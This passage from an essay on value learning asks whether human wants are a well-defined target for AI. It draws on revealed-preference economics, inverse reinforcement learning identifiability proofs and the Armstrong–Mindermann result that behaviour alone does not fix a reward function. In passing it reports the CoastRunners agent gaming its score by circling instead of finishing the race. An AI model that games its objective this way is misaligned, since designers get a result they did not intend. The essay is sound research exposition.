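# Is "what humans want" a well-defined target? Inferring values from behaviour, and the indeterminacy of human values

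## What can "what humans want" mean?

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence about them, instead of giving it a fixed objective. Designers who write an objective by hand tend to leave something out, and a capable system that pursues the incomplete version can do real damage. People constantly provide evidence of what they care about when they choose, complain, ask for things and change their minds. Whether anyone can turn that evidence into a target for an AI system depends on what "what humans want" means, and the phrase can mean several different things. These often coincide, but when they don't, someone has to decide which one counts.

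A hypothetical person, Ruth, says she wants to be asleep by eleven, but most nights she lies in bed scrolling on her phone until one. One calm afternoon, she thinks it over and decides she would cut most of the late nights but keep some, such as the Fridays when an old friend abroad is awake. Psychologists call her habit bedtime procrastination, which means choosing to put off sleep despite foreseeable bad effects the next day.

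Now suppose her phone has an assistant that can lock apps. If it goes by her words, it locks them at eleven every night. If it goes by her behaviour, it leaves the feed running until one. If it goes by her reflection, it locks the feed on most nights, leaves it open on a few, and has to work out which nights those are. On a Tuesday, it would lock the feed if it went by her words or her reflection, but not if it went by her behaviour. On a Friday, it would lock the feed only if it went by her words.

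A stated preference is one that a person reports in words. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. An idealised preference is one that a person would have under specified better conditions, such as full information and careful thought.

### Six targets for an AI system

The standard list of options comes from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes six things an AI system could align with, mostly for the simple case of one person and one system. The table paraphrases his definitions and applies them to Ruth's phone.

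| Target | The assistant does... | What happens at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what Ruth tells it to do | She typed "lock my phone at eleven", so everything locks, including the alarm clock and her mother's calls |
| Expressed intentions | what she meant | The feed locks; the alarm and the calls still work |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | The feed runs until one |
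| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | The feed locks on most nights and stays open on some |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | The feed locks whenever she is short of sleep, Fridays included |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | A reminder and no more, if an adult's evening is her own affair; a firm lock, if she drives a school bus at six |

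Gabriel moves down this list by raising objections. Instructions can fail because they are taken too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and so did the programmers who trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where it circled endlessly without finishing the race. A system that grasped intentions would avoid this, though it would need to understand a good deal of language and culture. But intentions can rest on bad information, and people may have none when something unforeseen comes up. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, which makes an intention easy to reconstruct afterwards. If the lock makes Ruth miss an urgent message at midnight, she can honestly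 say that she never intended that outcome.

The great advantage of revealed preferences is that the data exist. Gabriel's practical worry is that many different aims fit the same behaviour, and that behaviour covers only the situations people meet, which leaves out most emergencies. His deeper worry is about authority, since the fact that Ruth scrolls may not give anyone a reason to help her scroll. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had little all her life may want little. Four years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeated the six options and reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because a person can click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting her values.

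A system that learns from behaviour also gives people a reason to change how they behave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive part, which decides how long she stays. Suppose Ruth watches angry videos for forty minutes and cookery videos for ten, but would rather see cookery. Even if she opens every cookery video she is offered, a recommender that earns by the minute does better with angry videos unless she opens fewer than a quarter of them (ten divided by forty). So she has to turn down more than three out of four angry videos to get her preference across. She is then choosing videos to influence the recommender, so her behaviour is no longer a plain record of what she wants.

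Informed preferences are meant to exclude such slips. But as Gabriel says, the approach is then no longer strictly empirical, since nobody can observe the rational and fully informed Ruth. It also doesn't exclude every bad aim. If rationality only means choosing effective means to one's ends, it is compatible with any ends. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting a life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are worthless. Theories of idealised preference also differ over which conditions the idealised Ruth should meet.

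Interests and values are rival targets for an AI system, and perhaps good ones, but they aren't really readings of the word "want". Giving up coffee may be best for Ruth even if she doesn't want to in any sense: she has never said she would like to, she drinks it every day, and on reflection she would carry on. Gabriel sees the attraction of interests, because people disagree less about the ingredients of a good life than about rationality. But he objects that what is in someone's interest may still be wrong (theft, for instance), and he ends up favouring values, in the form of principles that can combine a person's direction with moral limits. He adds that in practice a system would align with beliefs about value, not with value itself. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that this notion of values is too vague to apply, and proposes defining values as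 the criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. By that test, being there for a distant friend could be one of Ruth's values, but getting enough sleep could not if she wants it only to be alert at work.

AI companies don't pick one row of the table either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is meant to balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. A user may rely on the model in ways that she "would endorse on reflection". These are sensible instructions for an assistant, and Ruth would probably be happy with them on most evenings. But the balancing is the hard part, and the document relies on examples and judgement for it rather than a formula.

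### Wants, plans and behaviour

A precise discussion of inferring wants requires a few terms from the mathematics of decision-making. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) provides the clearest set.

A policy is a full account of what an agent would do in every situation. Ruth's policy includes "in bed at eleven with the phone in reach: scroll" and also what she would do if the phone were in the kitchen, if she had a flight at six, and so on through cases that will never arise. A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions, and so represents what an agent is after; Armstrong and Mindermann let the numbers run from −1 to 1. Between the two stands the planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. All of a person's skill, forgetfulness, impatience and bias goes into the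 planner. Writing *R* for the reward function, *p* for the planner and π for the policy, the relation is

*p*(*R*) = π.

A pair (*p*, *R*) that yields the policy is a decomposition of it. An observer sees at most π, and wants *R*.

A system could copy behaviour without inferring a reward function, but an assistant that copied Ruth would keep the feed open until one. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that learned what people care about could do better by them than they do themselves. To do better than Ruth, the system must know which parts of her behaviour serve her aims and which are mistakes, so it must learn about her planner as well as her reward function.

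Ruth's evenings can be decomposed in at least two ways. In one, late scrolling has a high reward and sleep a low one, and the planner is competent, so Ruth is getting what she wants. In the other, sleep has the high reward, but the planner fails whenever a phone is within reach. Both produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general, and that even complete knowledge of a policy does not single out a reward function. Observation alone cannot establish what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, so an observer has to add an assumption about this, which they call a normative assumption.

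Researchers often make such assumptions, sometimes openly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) studies platforms whose users have an impulsive side and a long-run side, and treats the long-run side's preferences as the "actual" ones. Most people would agree with that choice for Ruth on a Tuesday, but the researchers could not have derived it from click records. The choice looks less obvious on a Friday, because a self with only long-run concerns might never stay up for anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if preferences form layers across different time horizons, it is unclear which layer has authority.

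### Two ways of having no answer

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* also gives an everyday example. A guest has been eating from a bowl of chips, and the host gets up to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may be silently hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The guest's behaviour so far fits both. This is underdetermination, where the evidence fits several answers, though one of them may be true. The guest may well know which is true, and the host could find out by asking, or by moving the bowl to the far table and watching what happens.

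Suppose a woman tells her brother, who is booking the hall, that she wants a small wedding. He needs to know whether forty-one guests would be too many. She would be glad of twenty and would not call two hundred small, but nothing she has ever thought, felt or done makes forty acceptable and forty-one too many. If he insists on a number, she can give him one, but she would then be making a decision, not reporting one she had already made. Her want is indeterminate on this point, meaning that no fact makes either answer true, so even a perfect record of her life and a perfect scan of her brain would not help her brother. Her want still firmly excludes two hundred guests, which shows that indeterminacy can be confined to part of a range.

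Ruth's evenings may contain some of each. She may stay up because she loses track of time, or because she wants a few hours to herself after a day spent on other people. The second motive is common enough that Chinese has a term for it, usually translated as "revenge bedtime procrastination". The two can look alike from outside, but there is plausibly a fact about which one keeps her up on a given night. There may be no such fact about exactly how many late evenings a year she would keep. She would keep some, and not every night, but there may be no right answer between thirty and thirty-five.

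Underdetermination and indeterminacy call for different remedies. If the available evidence underdetermines what someone wants, one can look for other kinds of evidence or defend an assumption. No evidence can settle what is indeterminate, so somebody has to decide, or the system has to act in a way that is acceptable across the whole range of answers.

Even if every possible observation of Ruth's behaviour fits many reward functions, she may still have a true one, because something in her thoughts, feelings or brain might favour it over the others. The proof about policies would show that she has none only if her behaviour were all there is to her wants. Some people believe that it is, but this is a further claim that the proof does not contain.

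Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* debated this issue. One responded to the common argument that people have no true utility function because they contradict themselves (a utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them). He said that one could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function for which that sequence is optimal. Another objected that ranking the sequences would itself involve difficult judgement calls, and that one would worry about making mistakes by a standard nobody can properly describe. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Given a ranking, the function exists, but the dispute is over whether Ruth has one ranking or several that she would accept equally.

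### Three questions to keep apart

The question "Is what humans want a well-defined target?" combines three questions: which notion of wanting is meant, whether evidence can reveal it, and whether it has one answer. Answering one doesn't settle the others. If "what Ruth wants" means only what she does at eleven o'clock, evidence reveals it easily and there is one answer, but that answer is of little use to an assistant meant to improve on her behaviour. What she would want on reflection is more useful but much harder to observe, and it may not have a single answer. In the bride's case, her wish is plain and her brother has all the evidence there is, but no number is the correct one.

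Großmann similarly distinguishes the normative problem of choosing the target, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes. Change over time is a difficulty, but it should not count as indeterminacy, because Ruth may want one definite thing this year and another next year.

Value learning needs an answer to all three questions because a failure on any one can go unnoticed. If a team hasn't chosen a notion of what humans want, it may train a system on people's choices and then advertise it as serving their values. If the evidence cannot reveal the chosen notion, more data of the same kind will make the system more confident but not more accurate. If there is no single answer, a system built to output one will do so anyway, and its users will have no way to tell that the answer was made up.

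Research papers often don't say which notion of values they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample was also collected by following citations from four papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback, which was bound to raise the share that equates values with preferences. Even so, the habit is widespread. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "preferentist" approach, which assumes, among other things, that preferences represent human values adequately and that an AI system should therefore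 satisfy them.

The example of the woman and her phone involves only one person, but "humans" is plural. Alignment research, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes, has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single operator. When more people are involved, they disagree. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. The low counts are weak evidence of disagreement, because people who write a few unprepared sentences leave out much that they care about. The direct conflicts are better evidence. Some respondents wanted guardrails on the model and others rejected them. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different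 things by it, including sourced claims, expert opinion and a willingness to voice unpopular views.

Disagreement between people is a further problem, and solving it would not settle what each person wants. If Ruth's partner wants the lights out at eleven, a rule for settling their differences has to be based on what they each say, what they do, or what they would accept on reflection, and for Ruth these three differ.

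## Would the choices of people who never erred show what they want?

Ruth's late nights are hard to interpret because some of them may be mistakes. Suppose instead that a person always chooses the option she wants most. An observer who knows this should be able to work out her wants from her choices. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how much an observer can learn this way, and computer scientists took up a similar question around 2000. Flawless choices reveal a good deal about what a person wants, but not everything.

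### What consistent shopping shows

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson wanted to base a theory of shopping only on prices and purchases, without utility, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson required that she never reveal the opposite preference at other prices, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

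A shopper's choices can easily be inconsistent. Coffee costs £2 a packet and tea £1, and she spends £9 on four packets of coffee and one of tea. One packet of coffee and four of tea would have cost her £6. A month later the prices have swapped, and she spends £9 on the second bundle, although the first would now have cost £6. Each time she paid £3 extra to get the bundle she passed over the other time. If she always likes having more, no fixed ranking of bundles could produce both purchases. The purchases alone don't show whether her tastes changed, she had tea-drinking guests, or she misread the labels.

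With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy the weak axiom and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hendrik Houthakker ruled this out in 1950 by extending the condition to chains of purchases. Sydney Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967) then addressed finite lists of purchases, which are what an observer really has. Hal Varian's 1982 version of the condition is that if a chain of purchases reveals A to be at least as good as B, the shopper never buys B when A would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem, a list satisfies this condition exactly when some utility function, on which more is better, makes every purchase the best she could afford.

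The proof shows how to build the function. For each purchase *t*, one looks for a utility number *U<sub>t</sub>* and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub>, roughly the worth of an extra pound on that day, such that for every other purchase *s*

*U<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *U<sub>t</sub>* + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of *s* at *t*'s prices − amount spent at *t*).

For the shopper above, this requires *U*₁ and *U*₂ each to be smaller than the other, which is impossible, since *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 3λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 3λ₂. If she had instead bought (5, 2) for £9 on the second trip, the conditions could be met, because (5, 2) would have cost £12 on the first trip and she could not have afforded it. For example, *U*₁ = 0, *U*₂ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = ½ would satisfy them.

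An observer learns very little from such a function. Only the order of its values matters, so 0 and 2 could as well be 0 and 2,000, and they don't measure how much she prefers one bundle to the other. Her purchases don't fully determine the order either. She could not afford (1, 8) on either trip, and some of the utility functions that fit her purchases rank it above (4, 1) while others rank it below. If prices never change and only her budget grows, a shopper who spends everything she has will pass the test whatever she buys.

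Even if she passes the test, we still don't know why she bought what she did. Someone who spends half her money on coffee and half on tea, whatever the prices, behaves exactly as if she were maximising the number of coffee packets multiplied by the number of tea packets. She may have that taste, or she may split the money in two because it saves thinking.

### Beliefs and menus

Daniel Hausman, in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* (2000), objected that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. Suppose Ruth stays up with her phone because she thinks her friend abroad is awake, but the friend has gone to bed early. An observer who knows the friend is in bed, and assumes Ruth knows it too, will conclude that she likes lying awake for its own sake. Ruth chose well given what she believed, so the objection applies even to people who always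 choose well.

One reply is to describe the options as Ruth sees them, so that she chose "staying up in case my friend writes". That gives the right preference, but the observer has to know her beliefs to write the description, which concedes Hausman's point. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) offers a more ambitious reply, showing how to infer beliefs and preferences together from choices between bets. If Ruth would rather win £10 if her friend is awake than win £10 if a fair coin lands heads, she thinks her friend is more than 50% likely to be awake.

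This works only if the prize is worth the same to her either way. Phone credit, for example, would be worth more to her when she has somebody to ring. A bet attracts her equally whether she values the prize at 20 and thinks she has a one in four chance of winning, or values it at 10 and thinks she has an even chance. Her bets reveal only the product of value and probability, so an observer has to assume something to separate them. Often the assumption is harmless, and often someone could ask Ruth what she expected. Hausman's objection therefore seems right about choices taken alone, but it concerns the evidence for what Ruth wanted that Friday and gives no reason to doubt that she wanted something definite.

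Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which breaks the consistency conditions, though there is nothing wrong with her choices. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if he offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the longer menu gives her information about her host, so it is partly a case of Hausman's problem. The apple example is harder to deal with, because the guest learns nothing from the second apple; its presence just means that taking the first is no longer rude.

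The usual reply is that "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" are different options, and that the guest ranks them consistently. That surely describes her correctly. But if any difference between menus can create a new option, no choices are inconsistent. We could say that the shopper with the coffee and tea prefers coffee at a high price to tea at a low price, and the violation would disappear. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed that a difference should count only if it makes it rational to prefer one option to the other. Manners would presumably count under this rule, and a few pence on the price of tea would not. To apply the rule, however, an observer has to judge what it is reasonable to care about, and so needs a normative assumption even if the chooser never makes mistakes.

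### From purchases to plans

Most behaviour can't be treated one choice at a time, as a shopper's purchases can, because what a person does now affects what she can do later, and she may put up with something unpleasant for the sake of what follows. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is meant for such cases. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to find every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Their environment consists of states, actions and the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

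*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the central theorem. A reward function fits the policy if and only if, in every state, taking the observed action brings at least as much total reward as taking any other action, assuming the policy is followed afterwards. These conditions are linear inequalities. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies them whatever the policy, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another.

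Ng and Russell suggested choosing from the reward functions that fit the observed actions the one under which those actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but it adds no evidence, and other rules would pick other reward functions.

The zero reward function is easy to dismiss as a description of anybody. A subtler ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied as a way for designers to alter a reward function without altering the best policy. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, replace the reward *R* with

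*R′* = *R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state when it enters and loses the state's potential when it leaves. Over a whole plan these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan, and that of the final state if the plan ends. If all plans end in the same state, or go on so long that discounting shrinks the last term to nothing, shaping changes every total by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other transformation guaranteed to preserve the best plan is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

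In an example with γ = 1, a walker can reach a lake by route G or route H, each in two legs. G gives rewards of 0 and then 10, while H gives 4 and then 4. We then assign potentials of 9 to the halfway point on G, −3 to the halfway point on H, and 0 to the start and the lake.

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, original | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| H, original | 4 | 4 | 8 |
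| G, shaped | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| H, shaped | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The walker takes G under either reward function, so no number of trips to the lake will distinguish the two functions. But a walker with the original function endures a dull first leg for the sake of the second, while a walker with the shaped one enjoys the first leg and hardly cares about the rest. If bad weather forces the trip to stop halfway, H is better under the original function, by 4 to 0, and G is better under the shaped one, by 9 to 1. If the second leg instead counts half as much, H is still better under the original, by 6 to 5, and G under the shaped one, by 9.5 to 4.5.

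This is a clear case of underdetermination, and an observer could get a good idea from a single shortened trip of whether she enjoys the first leg.

### How much remains open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour under the rationality models that researchers use most. Besides shaping, they describe a second way to change the rewards without changing behaviour, which matters when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. A commuter who values a punctual bus at 10 and a late one at 0 gets 5 from it on average. So does a commuter who values a punctual bus at 4 and a late one at 6. If walking is worth 4.5 to each, both take the bus. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change *S′*-redistribution. It alters the rewards of the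 possible next states but keeps the average for each action the same.

For a perfectly rational agent, the ambiguity goes far beyond these two changes. The observer sees which actions are best but learns nothing about how far the others fall short. Route H could be worth 8 to the walker, or 9.99, or −1,000, and she would take G regardless. Any reward function that fits her behaviour will yield a best plan in the environment where the observer learned it. But Skalse and Abate prove that, unless that environment has just one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that have the same best plans but rank the other plans differently. If a landslide closes route G, an observer who has only seen the walker take it does not know where she would like to go instead.

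Under noisy rationality, an agent chooses better options more often but makes random errors. In the standard form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action and β sets how reliably she picks the better one. With β = 1, the walker takes G, worth 10, about 88% of the time and H, worth 8, about 12%. An observer who knows β can calculate the difference of 2 from these frequencies. If there were a third route, the observer could use the walker's occasional trips along it to work out how its value compares. Skalse and Abate prove that for such an agent the only remaining ambiguities in the reward function are potential shaping and *S′*-redistribution, and neither affects the ranking of plans in the environment where the observer learned the reward function.

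An observer can learn more about what a person wants if she errs in a known way than if she never errs. How often she errs shows how much a choice matters to her, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This works only if the observer has the right account of her errors, and it isn't clear that people err so predictably.

Even then, the guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer learned the reward function. Suppose the bus service improves so that nine buses in ten run on time. The bus is now worth 9 to the first commuter, who should keep taking it, but 4.2 to the second, who should walk. Skalse and Abate show that the problem arises with any change in the probabilities, however slight, and also with any change in the discount factor, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. Some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are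 always as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a measure that tracks how badly a system could do by one reward function while pursuing another.

A tiny change can do this because the two rewards for the bus can be enormous as long as their average stays the same. A commuter who gets 1,000 from a punctual bus and −990 from a late one averages 5 when half the buses are punctual, and so does one with the two numbers swapped. If 51% are punctual, the first commuter's average rises to 24.9 and the second's falls to −14.9. Nobody feels that strongly about buses, so an observer could reasonably assume limits on how much a bus can matter, but the commuters' past behaviour does nothing to support that assumption.

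### Watching people in more than one environment

A natural remedy is to watch the same person in different circumstances. Amin and Singh show how far this can go by distinguishing two sources of ambiguity. Some reward functions differ only in their units: adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment. They regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between counting in dollars and counting in cents. Other reward functions differ in substance but imply the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, and a new experiment can help tell them apart.

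In one example, an agent in a grid of squares with walls always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Square *y* might be worth nothing to it, or might be worth a little, but not enough for a detour. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find that the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which shows how the values of the two squares compare.

If experimenters could design any environment, they would need few of them. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal and its rewards depend only on the state it is in. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Many such pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to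 either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, this takes about 21 experiments (seven for the best state, seven for the worst and seven to place all the others at once).

Amin and Singh call such freedom unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even for the best of the standard methods they tried, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, too much to pick out the squares worth 1. They recovered the rewards effectively with a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

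Observing a noisily rational agent in two environments can be enough to identify its rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied a close relative of the standard noisy model, in which the agent gives up some reward for variety in its actions. In a single environment with 100 states and 10 actions, there are 1,000 rewards to find. The agent's policy supplies only 900 independent numbers, nine for each state, because the ten action probabilities in a state must add up to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, which are the values the agent attaches to being in each state, given everything that may follow. The observer can choose these values at will and still find rewards that fit the policy. The observer therefore can't separate how much the agent likes an action now from how much it likes where the action leads. Cao and colleagues note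 that many earlier methods settled this by tacitly assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

A second environment can distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. If the noisily rational walker sometimes makes a trip that everyone knows will end after one leg, then on that trip, with β = 1, she would take H about 98 times in 100 under the original rewards and G nearly every time under the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, fix the rewards up to a constant as long as they differ enough in how actions lead to later states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two or three environments suffice. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can produce large errors in the rewards, so the inferred rewards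 may be unusable even if the environments pass the test.

In these proofs, the reward can depend on the state and perhaps the action, but not on the action's outcome. In the bus example the reward does depend on the outcome, but two different punctuality rates would still be enough to find the values of a punctual bus and a late one, given the value of walking. If buses could also be cancelled, there would be three values to find, and two rates would not be enough.

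For people, the remedy has further limits. Nobody may rearrange Ruth's life to see what she does, though some variation occurs anyway, such as a dead battery or an early flight. The proofs also assume that each state is worth the same to her wherever it occurs, and Sen's apple shows how that can fail. A night without the phone in a hotel that forbids phones may feel different to her from one at home. The proofs assume too that she and the observer agree about how the environment works, so Hausman's objection also applies. A commuter who wrongly believes that most buses are late will seem not to mind walking.

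Setting aside the units of reward, as Amin and Singh do, is also harmless only when one person is involved. An assistant that has to weigh Ruth's wish to read in bed against her partner's wish for darkness needs to know whose wish is stronger. If both choose perfectly, their choices can't show this, because multiplying all of Ruth's rewards by ten would not change what she does in any environment. If their choices are noisy, the assistant can tell strong wants from weak ones only if it knows how reliably each of them chooses.

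All of these results assume that the observer knows the person's planner, whether it is perfectly rational or noisy in a specific way. If the observer has to infer the planner from the same behaviour, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved comes back, and watching the person in more environments might not remove it.

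## Can choices show what people want if they err in unknown ways?

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows Ruth's whole policy π and how the world responds to each of her actions. This observer can predict everything she does, and so would learn nothing new by watching her in more environments. All that remains is to split π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*.

### Every reward function fits

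The basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour rules out planners that never output π, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

A small example shows what this means for an assistant that reasons with probabilities. Ruth's phone is either in reach or in the kitchen, where she would have to get up and fetch it. In each case she either scrolls or sleeps. A reward function gives +1 or −1 to each of the four combinations of place and action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. A policy picks one action for each place, so there are four policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. The assistant knows that Ruth scrolls when the phone is in reach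 and sleeps when it is in the kitchen.

Take any one of the 16 reward functions. A planner that explains Ruth's behaviour by it must assign her actual policy to it, and may assign anything to the other 15. That leaves 4¹⁵ planners, exactly a quarter of the total, and the share is a quarter for every other reward function too. If the assistant considers all planners equally likely, whatever Ruth wants, then her behaviour has a probability of ¼ under each reward function. By Bayes' rule,

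P(*R* | π) = P(π | *R*) × P(*R*) / P(π) = ¼ × P(*R*) / ¼ = P(*R*).

The assistant ends up believing exactly what it believed before it saw her do anything.

Most of the 4.3 billion planners are arbitrary tables that bear no relation to how anyone decides, so nobody should consider them all equally likely. But even if the assistant narrows them down to two, its view of what Ruth wants when the phone is in reach can still come entirely from what it assumed about her planner. Suppose one planner is greedy, meaning it picks the action with the higher reward and sleeps if there is a tie. The other does what the greedy planner would do if every reward had its sign reversed. With the greedy planner, three of the 16 reward functions fit Ruth's behaviour, and in all three she prefers scrolling to sleeping when the phone is in reach. With the opposite planner, another three fit, and in all three she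 would rather sleep then. If the assistant starts out 90% sure that Ruth is greedy and has no prior opinion about her rewards, it will end up 90% sure that she would rather scroll. If it starts at 10%, it will end at 10%.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's argument, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that premises about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption. They liken behaviour to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be. The comparison is imperfect, because "Ruth wants more sleep" seems only to describe Ruth, and someone could accept it without thinking that she ought to get more. But calling a late night a mistake means judging that she ought to have done something else, at least by her own standards, and an observer can't split her policy into a planner and a reward function without making such judgements.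 Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" therefore seems to apply more clearly to the planner than to the reward function.

### How badly a helper can do

If an assistant can't identify Ruth's reward function, there is a limit to how well even a cautious policy can be guaranteed to do whatever she wants. The limit comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. They measured performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done if it had known the true rewards. They proved that if any error in the signal is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann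 apply this bound to inferring what people want by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted signal of her reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals the assistant could achieve under *R*, and *V* the total its chosen policy achieves. Its regret under *R* is *M* − *V*. Under −*R* every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −*m*, the assistant's policy gets −*V*, and its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. The largest regret anyone could incur is the widest gap between *M* and *m* for any reward function, so the assistant's regret is at least half that maximum under either that reward function or its negative.

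For example, suppose an assistant can lock Ruth's feed or leave it open on each of ten nights. If she wants sleep, each locked night is worth 1 and each open night −1. If she wants to scroll, these values are reversed. An assistant that always locks the feed has a regret of 0 if she wants sleep and 20 if she wants to scroll. Locking it every other night reduces the worst-case regret to 10, the lowest possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result for any sufficiently varied set of reward functions. In its example, an agent can do no better than alternate between two states, losing half the attainable value.

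These bounds describe the worst case and don't show how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if every error is possible, the signal has no real connection with the truth. They therefore restrict the possible errors, for instance by assuming that some states are known to be safe. The corresponding step for human behaviour is to restrict the possible planners, and the least controversial restriction seems to be a preference for simple explanations.

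### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face the same abundance of explanations. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 fit infinitely many rules, but most people would guess doubling because the other rules are more complicated. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how complicated something is, defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. An observer can give more weight to explanations with shorter programs, and this usually gets around theorems of the kind above. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong (2017) says he initially thought it might work here too.

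It doesn't, because some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are very short. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate. The table compares them with a sensible explanation of Ruth's evenings and with the mirror image of that explanation.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of routine |
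| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
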